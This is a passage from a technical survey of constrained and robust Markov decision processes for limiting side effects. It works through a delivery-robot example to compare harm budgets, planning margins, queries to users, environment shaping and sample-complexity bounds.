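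They keep every outcome in states from which the agent is likely to reach a risky state, and simplify the model elsewhere. They observe that this works better than improving the model in the risky states themselves, even though the equation would imply doing the latter. The threshold matters, because their experiments used the full model only where the estimated chance of reaching a risky state was at least 25%, and a single 10% chance of sliding would not qualify.

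### Planning with a margin

If the error in V_c is at most m, a planner that uses the budget d − m keeps the real harm within d. With d = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the delivery robot takes the short route with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. At λ* = 6, this adds 0.6 minutes, which brings the planned time to 15.4 minutes. At m = 0.2, the robot can only take the long route. If m is greater than 0.2, no policy is feasible, because even the long route, which is harmless in the model, might in reality soil the rug on more than one in five deliveries.

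A designer who relied on the general bound would need a margin of 1.9 for ε = 0.01, which is more than nine times the budget. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take a model about twenty times as accurate (ε ≈ 0.0005), and so much more data. It is much easier to work out how much harm can still follow from each state.

The margin keeps the robot within the real harm budget, but its plan may take longer than the best policy that meets that budget. In the model, that policy could appear to do up to 0.3 units of harm and take 14.2 minutes, 1.2 minutes less than the robot's plan. The model's estimate of each time may be off by up to 1.5 minutes, so the real loss is at most 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 minutes. Most of this comes from uncertainty about time, which a tighter harm budget does not reduce.

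A slack guarantee needs a margin of twice the possible error in each task value, because the slack compares the chosen policy with the best one for the task, and the model may overestimate the first and underestimate the second. If each task value can be off by 1.5 minutes, an owner who accepts a real loss of 6 minutes has to plan with a slack of 3 minutes. In the model, reducing the slack from 6 to 3 minutes raises the expected number of soilings from 0 to 0.5.

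An owner who accepts less than 3 minutes of slack gets no guarantee, even though the original slack problem always has a solution. Petrik and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for a planner that treats its model as correct. For costs between 0 and 1, the bound is γε/(1−γ)², twice the simulation lemma's bound. A limit stated as an absolute time, such as 16 minutes on average, needs only one margin because only one policy's time has to be estimated.

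### Requiring the budget to hold in every model

A single margin allows for the same error in every policy. Suppose the designer knows that the only uncertainty is on the long route, where the box may slip and soil the rug with a probability between 0 and 0.1. A robot that takes the short route with probability p then does at most p + 0.1(1 − p) units of harm. This bound stays within 0.2 as long as p is at most 1/9, and p = 1/9 gives a time of 15.33 minutes instead of 15.4.

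A robust constrained MDP does this for a whole set 𝒫 of transition models. The planner

maximises min V_r(π, P) subject to max V_c(π, P) ≤ d,

where both the minimum and the maximum run over the models P in 𝒫. The model that is worst for time need not be the one that is worst for harm.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that robust planning is NP-hard for general sets of transition models, even convex ones. The usual remedy is to assume (s, a)-rectangularity, meaning that the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for every other pair. A version of value iteration that uses the worst probabilities at every step can then compute a policy's worst-case value.

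*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. An s-rectangular set lets the probabilities vary independently between states but links those for different actions within a state. An r-rectangular set builds all the probabilities from a few shared components that vary independently. Assuming independence makes the computation possible but can be pessimistic. If a cleaner waxes one of two corridors each night, an (s, a)-rectangular set that allows for either corridor being slippery must also include a model in which both are.

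### Why ordinary duality can fail

The earlier proof of a zero duality gap averages the occupancy measures of two policies. The stationary policy with that average depends on the transition probabilities, so with several models there may be no single policy that matches the average in every model. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. The worst model for the task can differ from the worst model for the constraint, so the Lagrangian is no longer the value of one MDP with reward r − λc.

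*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example in which a robot moves between two states, A and B. The robot earns one unit of task reward for each step in A and one unit of a second reward for each step in B. The second reward must reach a required total. The robot starts in A, where it can stay or try to move to B. An attempt to move succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B, the robot always returns to A.

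If γ = 0.5 and the required total is 0.1, the best stationary policy tries to move 42% of the time and has a worst-case task value of 1.727. A robot can reach the dual bound of 1.755 by deciding once, before the run, either to try to move at every opportunity (with probability 0.45) or never to try. Under every model, the values of this mixture are averages of the values of the two policies, so the gap between the worst-case task value and the dual bound disappears. Finding the best mixture is still difficult because there is no ordinary MDP to solve for each λ.

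Memory can help in another way. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example in which a run passes through one of two rooms. One room gives a unit of task reward and the other gives a unit of safety reward. At the last step, the agent chooses which of the two rewards to collect, and it needs a total safety reward of at least 1. An agent that remembers its room collects whichever reward it is missing, so it gets one unit of each in every run. If the chance of entering either room may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, an agent that sees only its current state has to choose safety with probability 0.6, and its worst-case task reward is 0.8.

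Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state and impose the constraint again at every step where it can be met. This suits their example, but a budget on average harm also lets harmless runs offset harmful ones. Once a delivery robot has soiled the rug, it has exceeded a budget of 0.2, and no policy can bring it back within budget during that run.

### What the newer algorithms prove

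Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with the epigraph form, which turns the task value into a second constraint. Let T(π) be the worst-case task time and H(π) the worst-case harm. The algorithm looks for the smallest time limit y for which some policy satisfies

max{ T(π) − y, H(π) − d } ≤ 0.

In the delivery example with an exact model and d = 0.2, y = 15 is achievable and y = 14 is not. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to 14.8. For each y, the algorithm improves the policy in small steps, always working on the larger of the two terms. A Lagrangian method instead adds the two directions of improvement, and the 2024 paper shows that they can cancel at a poor policy.

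The paper claimed that this method finds a policy within ε of the best task value and within ε of the budget, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations. An erratum now withdraws the claim. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues found an example with three states and two possible models in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that moves in small steps stays at that policy.

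They also prove that the general problem has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP, because even deciding whether any policy meets all the budgets is NP-hard with (s, a)-rectangular sets. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. The policy's actions set the values, and each clause becomes a budget, so the proof doesn't show whether the problem is hard with only one budget.

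Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the search over y by minimising the larger of the scaled task cost and the worst constraint violation. Their method ran two to four times as fast as the epigraph algorithm on four test problems at γ = 0.9. They claim that it finds a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² iterations, for any number of budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the hardness result. They also assume that the optimal policy stays under every budget by a known margin. The delivery robot's optimal policy doesn't meet this condition because it uses its whole budget.

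Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the algorithm from the paper with the two-state example, updates the policy to reduce a constraint violation if there is one and to increase the task value otherwise. After T iterations, its error is on the order of 1/√T plus a term proportional to the largest distance between models in the set. The second term affects both the task loss and the constraint violation, and more computation does not remove it. According to the paper, a method that ignores model uncertainty should have a bound of the same form. RRPO's guarantee is therefore not clearly stronger than that of an ordinary plan with a margin.

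Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. With an (s, a)-rectangular set of models, a designer can plan with a budget tightened by some margin, compute the worst-case harm of the resulting policy, and adjust the margin until that harm is at most d. The final policy is safe for every model in the set, although it may not be the fastest safe policy. In the example with the slipping box, a margin of 0.089 is enough.

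### Running the policies under changed dynamics

The table shows what happens in that example if the box actually slips on 10% of trips along the long route, assuming that a slip doesn't add any time.

| Plan | Probability of the short route | Minutes | Planned soilings | Real soilings | Excess over 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model taken as exact | 0.2 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Margin of 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 | none |
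| Robust | 0.111 | 15.33 | 0.111 | 0.2 | none |

The RRPO paper includes an experiment of this kind on a 4 × 6 grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for an ordinary move and 1 for hitting an obstacle. It also incurs a separate cost of 1 whenever it hits an obstacle or tries to leave the grid, and the expected total cost has to stay below 0.2. Every move succeeded in training, but the agent sometimes slipped in the test environment.

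The non-robust version of the algorithm learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the limit on a slippery floor. RRPO learned a longer path that stays within the limit even in the worst case. Neither path incurs the separate cost when every move succeeds, so the longer path offered the non-robust version no advantage. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the grid containing a path that stays safe despite the slipping. If slipping made every path too risky, robust planning could show only that no policy meets the limit.

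## When the side effects are not known in advance

The bounds on harm so far require someone to supply c(s, a) or a general measure of impact. Often nobody can, because the robot's designers didn't consider the rug. The robot then has to plan with an estimate, ĉ, that it learns from people or from its own experience. Errors in ĉ can make the robot choose a slower plan, but unlike errors in the transition model, they don't affect its estimate of how long any given plan takes.

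### What a wrong penalty changes

As shown earlier, a planner with a slack of δ loses at most δ of task value, however inaccurate ĉ is. This holds as long as the side effects don't interfere with the task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that don't. If dirt from the rug made the wheels slip, the transition model would be wrong as well, and the slack would need the margins described in the previous section.

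The harm is less secure. Suppose ĉ is within ε of c for every state and action. The discounted weights of the steps add up to 1/(1−γ), so the learned harm and the real harm of any policy differ by at most ε/(1−γ). Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest learned harm within the slack, and π* the one with the lowest real harm within it. Then

V_c(π̂) ≤ V_ĉ(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V_ĉ(π*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V_c(π*) + 2ε/(1−γ).

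The error counts twice because ĉ may understate the harm of the chosen policy and overstate the harm of the better one. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the robot may do up to 4 units more harm than necessary. No smaller bound holds in general. If one way of driving does 0.2 units of harm per step forever, another does none, and ĉ is 0.1 for both, the planner may pick the harmful one and do 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4 units of avoidable harm.

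For the delivery robot, a bound of 4 soilings is useless, since the short route causes only one. To guarantee at most half a soiling more than necessary, ε would have to be 0.0125 or less. If the robot can do harm only while it is under way, an ε of 0.019 is enough for the same guarantee when choosing between the two routes. The routes last 10 and 16 discounted minutes, so the combined error is at most 26ε.

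Validating a learned model usually gives an average error, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the error is at most ε everywhere. Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and choose its settings by mean squared error. Suppose a model is exactly right about 999 of 1,000 actions but predicts no harm for the other, which does one unit of harm. The average error is 0.001, but ε is 1. Because the planner favors actions with a low predicted penalty, it is especially likely to choose one whose harm the model has missed.

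A designer can avoid this problem if ĉ never understates the harm. Then V_c(π̂) ≤ V_ĉ(π̂), and the planner can compute the right-hand side without knowing ε. Overstated harm can still cause needless detours, but the slack limits their length.

A designer has to assume something about how harm varies between states to bound the error where the agent has no data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an algorithm that learns an unknown constraint by expanding a region it has certified as safe, then maximises reward inside that region. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an "uncertainty quantifier", built from either generalised linear models or a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction). It guarantees with high probability that the agent violates no constraint, again under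 assumptions about the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which adjusts the penalty weight from observed errors, does not use such a bound, but it guarantees only a long-run rate of bad outcomes.

### Learning the penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways for an agent to learn about side effects. When the feedback is not numerical, the agent records a fixed penalty k, equal to the largest penalty in the problem.

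| Feedback | What the agent receives | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a random state and action | That penalty | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | "No" to any action with a side effect | 0 or k | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | "No" only to severe side effects | 0 or k | The agent never learns about mild harm |
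| Corrections | An acceptable action whenever a person stops the run | k for every other action in that state | Needs constant supervision and penalises harmless alternatives |
| Demonstrations | Complete runs by a person | k wherever its own plan differs | Says nothing about states the person did not visit |
| Exploration | A penalty signal after each action | That penalty | Can be unsafe outside a simulator |

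The experiments used five box-pushing grids and five driving grids. Pushing the box incurred a penalty of 5 on one surface and 10 on another. In the driving problems, going fast through a puddle incurred a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was near. The car could always avoid the penalty by driving slowly, which cost 2 per move instead of 1.

Where side effects were avoidable, random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalties after 500 of a maximum 7,000 queries. Corrections also needed few samples. Lenient approval did worse because it left out mild harm, and demonstrations did not always help, even with a larger budget. The modified version of relative reachability did poorly at every budget.

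Agents that explored took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and all three rates worked about equally well. Their data came mostly from states near the ordinary route, but this was often sufficient. That fits the bound above, whose proof relies on the accuracy of ĉ only along the chosen policy and the best one. When the slack is small, both policies tend to stay close to the ordinary route.

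The agents did well after 500 queries partly because they had little to learn. In box-pushing, the penalty depended on whether the agent was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, for six combinations in all. The driving penalty depended on three yes-or-no features. Learning a penalty that depends on dozens of features would probably take far more feedback.

In the box-pushing problems where every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface, the agents had to choose the lesser harm within the 15% slack. Strict approval did worse on these problems because it assigns the same value, k, to both surfaces. Most other kinds of feedback performed about as well as before, and demonstrations improved to match them.

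Leaving the relevant feature out of the state caused a more basic failure. When the box-pushing agent's state recorded only whether it was pushing, the same state and action got approval on bare floor and disapproval on the rug. In the delivery example, if the robot learns that pushing does 0.1 units of harm per minute on average, it estimates 1 unit of harm for the short route and 1.6 for the long one. It therefore takes the short route however much slack it has, and soils the rug every time. More feedback doesn't help, because ε cannot fall below half the difference in harm between two situations the agent cannot tell apart.

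### Asking before changing anything

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, instead treat every change as forbidden until a person permits it. They describe each state by its features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent solves the usual linear program with the added constraint that x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If the model is right, the resulting policy never changes a locked or unknown feature, even temporarily.

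This can be very slow, so the agent may ask the user about up to k unknown features before it starts. It first identifies which features are worth asking about.

1. Find the best plan with all unknown features permitted, and list the ones it changes.
2. Lock different subsets of that list, smallest first, and solve the problem again for each. Add any further features that the new plans change.
3. Stop when no subset of the list remains to be considered.

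In an example with a carpet, three boxes and three doors, one of them already open, the fastest plan to reach a light switch crosses the carpet. With the carpet locked, the next plan moves a box and opens a door. The search ends with the carpet, two boxes and one door listed as relevant. No best plan would change the remaining unknown features, whatever the user said. In the worst case, the number of subsets doubles with each relevant feature, but here the algorithm could skip 11 of the 16.

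The agent then chooses its question by minimax regret. For each question, it finds the case in which another question would have saved the most additional time, and it picks the question for which this worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the long route is safe and may ask one question, either about soiling the rug or about opening a door that would allow a 12-minute route.

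| What the owner would permit | Minutes after asking about the rug | Minutes after asking about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Only soiling the rug | 10 | 16 |
| Only opening the door | 16 | 12 |
| Both | 10 | 12 |
| Neither | 16 | 16 |

Asking about the rug loses at most 4 minutes compared with asking about the door, and asking about the door can lose 6. The robot therefore asks about the rug, even if the owner were almost certain to refuse, because minimax regret ignores probabilities.

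The user's answer can only add to the available plans, so the robot never does worse than the safe plan it started with. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the question with the lowest worst-case regret. This guarantee bounds task performance relative to the best question of the same size. It doesn't limit how much worse the robot can do than the fastest plan, and an owner who refuses both requests is left with a plan that takes 16 minutes.

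In tests on 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared, and took much less time. A simpler greedy method did almost as well for small questions, but fell behind when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Approximations that speed up the choice of question don't weaken the safety guarantee, because safety depends only on the plan the agent finally carries out.

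The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the transition model and that the user answers correctly. It also assumes that the feature list contains everything the user cares about, so a robot with no feature for the rug will not avoid the rug or ask about it. The method for choosing questions assumes that whether the user permits changes to one feature is independent of whether they permit changes to another.

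### When no safe plan is known

If the robot has no safe plan, it cannot choose questions by how much the answers would improve that plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. A safe plan must also reach the goal, which rules out standing still. The robot starts with a probability that the user will permit each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

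Suppose every route requires opening a door, after which the robot must either cross a carpet or move a box. The two plans need {door, carpet} and {door, box}. If the robot finds a locked feature in each of these sets, it has proved that no safe plan exists. The minimal sets of refusals that would block both plans are {door} and {carpet, box}. If the robot finds a permitted feature in each of those, it has proved that a safe plan exists.

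Zhang and colleagues use both lists to choose the next question. A feature's score is the chance of permission times the share of unresolved blocking sets that contain it, plus the chance of refusal times the share of unresolved plans that need it. If the chance of permission is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for the carpet and the box, the scores are

- door: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75,
- carpet or box: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

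The robot asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average, the lowest average possible. If it started with whichever feature of the most promising plan is most likely to get permission, it would need 2.24 on average.

Choosing questions by this score does not always minimize how many are needed. If permission is 90% likely for the door but only 10% likely for each of the others, this method still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second, slower method estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer. It starts with the carpet or the box and needs 2.09 on average.

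In 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, finding each optimal question took about 41 seconds, far longer than either method took. Zhang and colleagues have no bound on how many extra questions their methods may ask. They do guarantee that the robot eventually reaches the right conclusion, since in the worst case it asks about every unknown feature. The guarantee requires that features change only when the robot changes them.

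The proof that no safe plan exists is useful because the robot can report it and stop. A slack planner would instead continue with the task and minimize the harm. The better choice depends on the harm, since most owners would accept a dirty rug to get a delivery but would not accept an escaped cat.

### Harm that depends on the whole run

The varnish wears through on the third crossing, so neither a penalty per action nor a locked feature suits it. Adding a count of crossings to the state works only if the designer already knows about the varnish. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) has the agent learn such a counter from complete runs that people have labelled as harmless, mild or severe.

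A finite state controller is a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. It moves between them as it observes the run and predicts a category at the end. For the varnish, four nodes could stand for zero, one, two, and three or more crossings. The learning algorithm is given only the observations and the final labels. It alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through and adjusting the controller's probabilities to fit those estimates.

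The planner then treats each pair of a node and a state as one state of a larger MDP, in which the harm no longer depends on history. It solves a linear program that allows some slack on the task and sets a separate limit on each category of harm. With eight nodes, the larger MDP has about eight times as many states. Because the program limits both the loss on the task and the harm, it may have no solution.

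The limit on harm holds exactly for the harm that the controller predicts. The real chance of a harmful run satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(controller predicts harm) + P(harm that the controller misses).

Accuracy on old runs doesn't bound the last term, because the new policy is chosen to produce runs that the controller classifies as harmless. The planned frequency is also a discounted count, so with γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 allows a real frequency of about 0.13 if every run lasts 30 steps.

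The controllers reached about 90% accuracy after training on 75 runs for box-pushing and 300 for driving. In box-pushing, severe harm meant dirtying more than a quarter of the rug. The program had no solution when the slack was 15% of the task value, but at 20% and 25% the planned policies caused no harm in 10,000 simulated runs. The driving policies caused no harm at any of the three slacks, even though the learned controller was only about 89% accurate on test runs.

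Srivastava and colleagues also confirmed in a test how strict the local slack rule is. A robot could keep the rug clean by wrapping its box at a cost of 5 units, exactly equal to its slack. The new planner wrapped the box. The lexicographic planner allowed a shortfall of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 per action, so it soiled the rug even with a perfect model of the side effects.

Someone still has to tell the controller what to observe, such as puddles and pedestrians. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) uses a recurrent neural network to estimate the probability of each category of harm from the sequence of states and actions in a run. The method limits the average of these estimates and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, as in the primal-dual algorithm.

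Changing the policy is the difficult part. A simple method makes every action in a harmful run less likely, including those unrelated to the harm. Low and colleagues instead use a known transition model to compute how the network's output would change with each action, so they correct mainly the actions that led to the harm. On box-pushing grids where harm immediately followed an action, their method averaged a penalty of 0.3, compared with 59 for the simple method and 0.76 for an agent that learned from strict approval. In driving, the penalties were 3.0, 5.1 and 8.2 respectively, but the results varied so much between runs that this ranking is less certain.

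They also tested harm that builds up over time, such as a server room that stays too warm for several steps in a row. They aimed for at least 95% of runs to have no side effects. The policies almost always met this target in a navigation task, and most training runs in the heating task ended with a safe policy. The networks were about 99% accurate but needed close to 200,000 labelled runs for each task. The method's guarantee is also weaker than the linear program's. The method can end at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy, though a very different policy might be better, and the limit on side effects applies only to the network's estimates.

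### Changing the surroundings

The methods so far look for a better policy in a fixed environment, where no policy can beat the Pareto front. A person can move the front by covering the rug with a protective sheet, because the short route then takes 10 minutes and does no harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The person must know what the harm is, but the robot doesn't need to, so the method still works when the robot's state lacks the relevant features. It can also handle harm that depends on a whole run.

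They distinguish three properties of a change to the environment. It is admissible if the robot can still complete its task within its slack and does no more harm than before. It is proper if it also brings the harm within the person's tolerance. It is robust if every policy within the slack keeps the harm within that tolerance. Three changes to the delivery building illustrate the difference, with a slack of 6 minutes and a tolerance of zero.

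| Change | Soilings on the short route | Soilings on the long route | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold back half of the rug | 0.5 | 0 | Admissible |
| Move the rug to the long route | 0 | 1 | Admissible and proper |
| Cover the rug | 0 | 0 | Admissible, proper and robust |

In the algorithm, the robot first plans for its task alone and shows the person some sample runs. If these do too much harm, the person tries the change with the greatest benefit, which is the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change. The robot plans again, and the person rejects the change if the robot can no longer finish within its slack. They repeat this with other changes until the harm is tolerable, no remaining change has a positive benefit, or no changes are left. The person keeps the version with the least harm.

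The original environment is one of the candidates, so the result is always admissible. It may not be proper, because every change may leave too much harm or cost more than the harm it prevents. The algorithm does not check for robustness. Even the guarantee of admissibility depends on the sample runs. If the robot slips onto the rug in one run out of twenty, ten sample runs will include no slip about 60% of the time.

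Some changes don't affect the robot's policy, since they alter only features its plan doesn't depend on. Covering the rug is one such change, and it doesn't slow the robot down. In simulated box-pushing problems with 24 possible changes, the person needed at most five sample runs to find a change of this kind that prevented the side effects. The robots that learned from feedback failed to prevent them, but the test allowed these robots no slack, so they could not take any detour that added time. In a driving problem with potholes, trying all the changes prevented the side effects after ten sample runs, while trying only four changes reduced them.

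The algorithm also assumes a single robot that repeats a single task. Saisubramanian and colleagues do not model the ways a permanent change can interfere with later tasks or other robots.

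## How much data a guarantee needs, and what happens during learning

A planner that allows for errors in its transition model needs a bound on how large those errors can be, and this bound usually comes from data. The number of samples a guarantee requires is called its sample complexity, and it depends on what is being guaranteed. It also matters where the agent collects the samples, because an agent that soils a rug while learning does real damage in a home but not in a simulator.

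### Sampling from a simulator

Suppose the designer has a generative model, which is a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals for a policy π̂ computed from such samples. Both require a task value within ε of the best feasible policy's:

V_r(π̂) ≥ V*(d) − ε.

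Relaxed feasibility adds V_c(π̂) ≤ d + ε, so the policy may exceed the budget a little. Strict feasibility adds V_c(π̂) ≤ d. Either goal has to hold with high probability over the draw of the samples. With S states and A actions, the total numbers of samples needed are, up to constants and logarithms,

- SA / [(1−γ)³ε²] for relaxed feasibility,
- SA / [(1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²] for strict feasibility.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The sample count under relaxed feasibility equals the known minimum for an unconstrained MDP, and Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the count under strict feasibility. The best earlier bound for a model-based method grew with S² instead of S, even under relaxed feasibility.

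Their algorithm samples every state and action equally often, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the resulting CMDP with the primal-dual method. Because the policy depends on the same samples as the model, it may look good only because of chance errors in those samples. The algorithm limits this risk by restricting λ to a finite grid and adding a tiny random amount to every reward, which makes one policy clearly the best for each λ on the grid. Only these policies need accurate value estimates. As before, the guarantee covers the mixture of policies from all rounds.

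The cube of the horizon comes from the way sampling errors add up. With N samples of a state and action, the estimated value of the next state is off by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of that value. By the equation behind the simulation lemma, the policy's total value is then off by about Σ x(s, a) σ(s, a)/√N. The weights x add up to 1/(1−γ) and σ can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which suggests an error of 1/[(1−γ)²√N]. But σ can't be that large at every step. The squared surprises along a run add up to roughly the variance of the run's total, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is therefore at most about

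1/√[(1−γ)³N].

Setting this equal to ε gives the relaxed count for one state and action.

### The price of allowing no violation

To rule out violations, the planner again needs a margin. If the model's estimates of harm can be off by Δ, the planner uses the budget d − Δ, which can be 2Δ less than the best feasible policy appears to need under the model. Each unit of this shortfall lowers task value by λ*, which the Slater bound limits to about 1/[ζ(1−γ)]. Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires a Δ of about ε(1−γ)ζ. Substituting this Δ for ε in the relaxed count gives the strict count.

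The ratio of the two counts is 1/[(1−γ)²ζ²], which is 400 for γ = 0.95 and ζ = 1. For the delivery robot with d = 0.2, ζ is 0.2, so the ratio is 10,000 with the same γ.

The same ε limits both the minutes lost and the soilings over budget, so the comparison is less stark than it looks. With ε = 1, relaxed feasibility allows the robot to soil the rug 1.2 times per delivery, although the owner allowed only 0.2. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ in general, and the smaller one then determines the amount of data needed. The table assumes γ = 0.95 and a tolerated task loss of 1 minute, and ignores constants and logarithms.

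| Harm allowed over budget | ζ | Accuracy needed for harm | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.05 | any | 0.05 | 3.2 million |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.2 million |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 80 million |

An owner who would accept 0.25 soilings instead of 0.2 therefore saves a factor of 25, not 10,000.

The lower bound for the strict case uses a family of SA + 1 CMDPs that differ only in the transition probabilities of a single state and action. An error of ε(1−γ)ζ in the estimated harm can make the best policy look infeasible, and avoiding that policy loses ε of reward. The proof needs a γ close to 1 and a small ε, and the bound applies to the hardest problems of a given size. In the delivery example, λ* is 6, far below the Slater bound of 100. A designer who could rely on that figure would need about 6² = 36 times the relaxed number of samples instead of 100²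 = 10,000 times. The designer doesn't need to know ζ in advance, because about SA/[(1−γ)³ζ²] further samples are enough to estimate it within a factor of two.

### Large models and endless tasks

Both counts grow with the number of states, so they are impractically large for a robot with a camera. Liu and colleagues, whose ceiling on the multiplier appeared earlier, replace the table of states with k known features. They assume that the rewards, the harm and the transition probabilities are all linear in those features. Relaxed feasibility then takes about k²/[(1−γ)⁴ε²] samples and strict feasibility about k²/[(1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²]. In both counts, k² replaces SA and there is one more factor of 1/(1−γ), so the ratio between them is unchanged.

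With a million state-action pairs, 50 features and γ = 0.95, k²/(1−γ) is 50,000, so the linear method needs a twentieth as much data as the tabular method. With more than about 220 features, it would need more. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the extra horizon factor comes from their analysis rather than from the problem itself. The linearity assumption matters more for side effects, since it fails if no feature records the rug.

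A patrolling robot's run has no natural end, and its owner may care about the long-run average per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the horizon with two properties of the environment. The bias span, h, is the largest lasting advantage of starting in one state rather than another. The transient time, B, is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The two sample counts are SA(B + h)/ε² and SA(B + h)/(ζ²ε²).

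Strictness requires about as much extra data here as in the discounted setting. The ratio is only 1/ζ², but ζ is now a margin per step. A discounted margin of 1 at γ = 0.95 comes to 0.05 per step, and 1/0.05² is again 400. The advantage of this setting is that a designer no longer has to choose a discount factor. If the robot recovers from any position within a few steps, B + h is small no matter how long it patrols.

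The result depends on a condition limiting how much a policy's discounted values can vary along a run. The part of the lower bound that involves B covers only methods that sample every state and action equally often. Another limitation is that a one-time harm, such as breaking a vase in the first hour, adds nothing to the long-run average unless the harm function counts harm at every step that the vase stays broken.

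### Learning by acting

Without a simulator, the robot has to learn on the real floor. The usual model divides its life into K episodes of H steps each, all from the same starting conditions. In episode k it follows a policy πₖ based on what it has seen so far. Regret is the task value lost while learning, against the best feasible policy, and violation is the harm in excess of the budget:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(d) − V_r(πₖ)], Violation(K) = Σₖ [V_c(πₖ) − d].

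Here values are expected, undiscounted totals over an episode.

Some exploration is necessary, because a robot can't learn how much time the short route saves without trying it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse four methods that explore through optimism. The most direct is OptCMDP.

1. From the data so far, form the set of all CMDPs that are statistically plausible.
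2. Find the policy and the plausible CMDP that together give the best task value within the budget. This is a linear program over occupancy measures.
3. Follow that policy for one episode, add the observations to the data, and repeat.

With high probability the real CMDP is in the set, so the program has a solution if the real problem has one, and its predicted task value is at least V*(d). The policy's regret in that episode is then at most the predicted task value minus the actual one. The predicted harm is at most d, so the excess harm is at most the actual harm minus the predicted harm. These differences are large only if the run passes through states and actions with little data, and each visit adds data. After n visits to a state and action, the uncertainty there is about 1/√n, and summing this over K visits gives about 2√K.

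Regret and violation therefore both grow like √K, multiplied by about H²√(S³A). Their averages per episode shrink towards zero, but their totals grow without limit. If learning has caused 10 soilings over budget after 100 deliveries and the total grows like √K, it will have caused 100 after 10,000 deliveries.

A second method, OptCMDP-bonus, accounts for uncertainty by adjusting the rewards and costs, which makes the linear program smaller by a factor of about S. The other two, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, adjust a multiplier between episodes and use only ordinary dynamic programming. They need much less computation, but their guarantees are weaker.

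### When errors cancel

Violation(K) adds up signed amounts, so harm below the budget in one episode offsets harm above it in another. If episodes alternate between 0.4 and 0 expected soilings, the violation of a budget of 0.2 is zero after every second episode. Counting only the excesses,

Violation₊(K) = Σₖ max(V_c(πₖ) − d, 0),

gives 0.2 in every other episode, or 0.1 on average. After 1,000 deliveries one measure shows 0 and the other shows 100 soilings.

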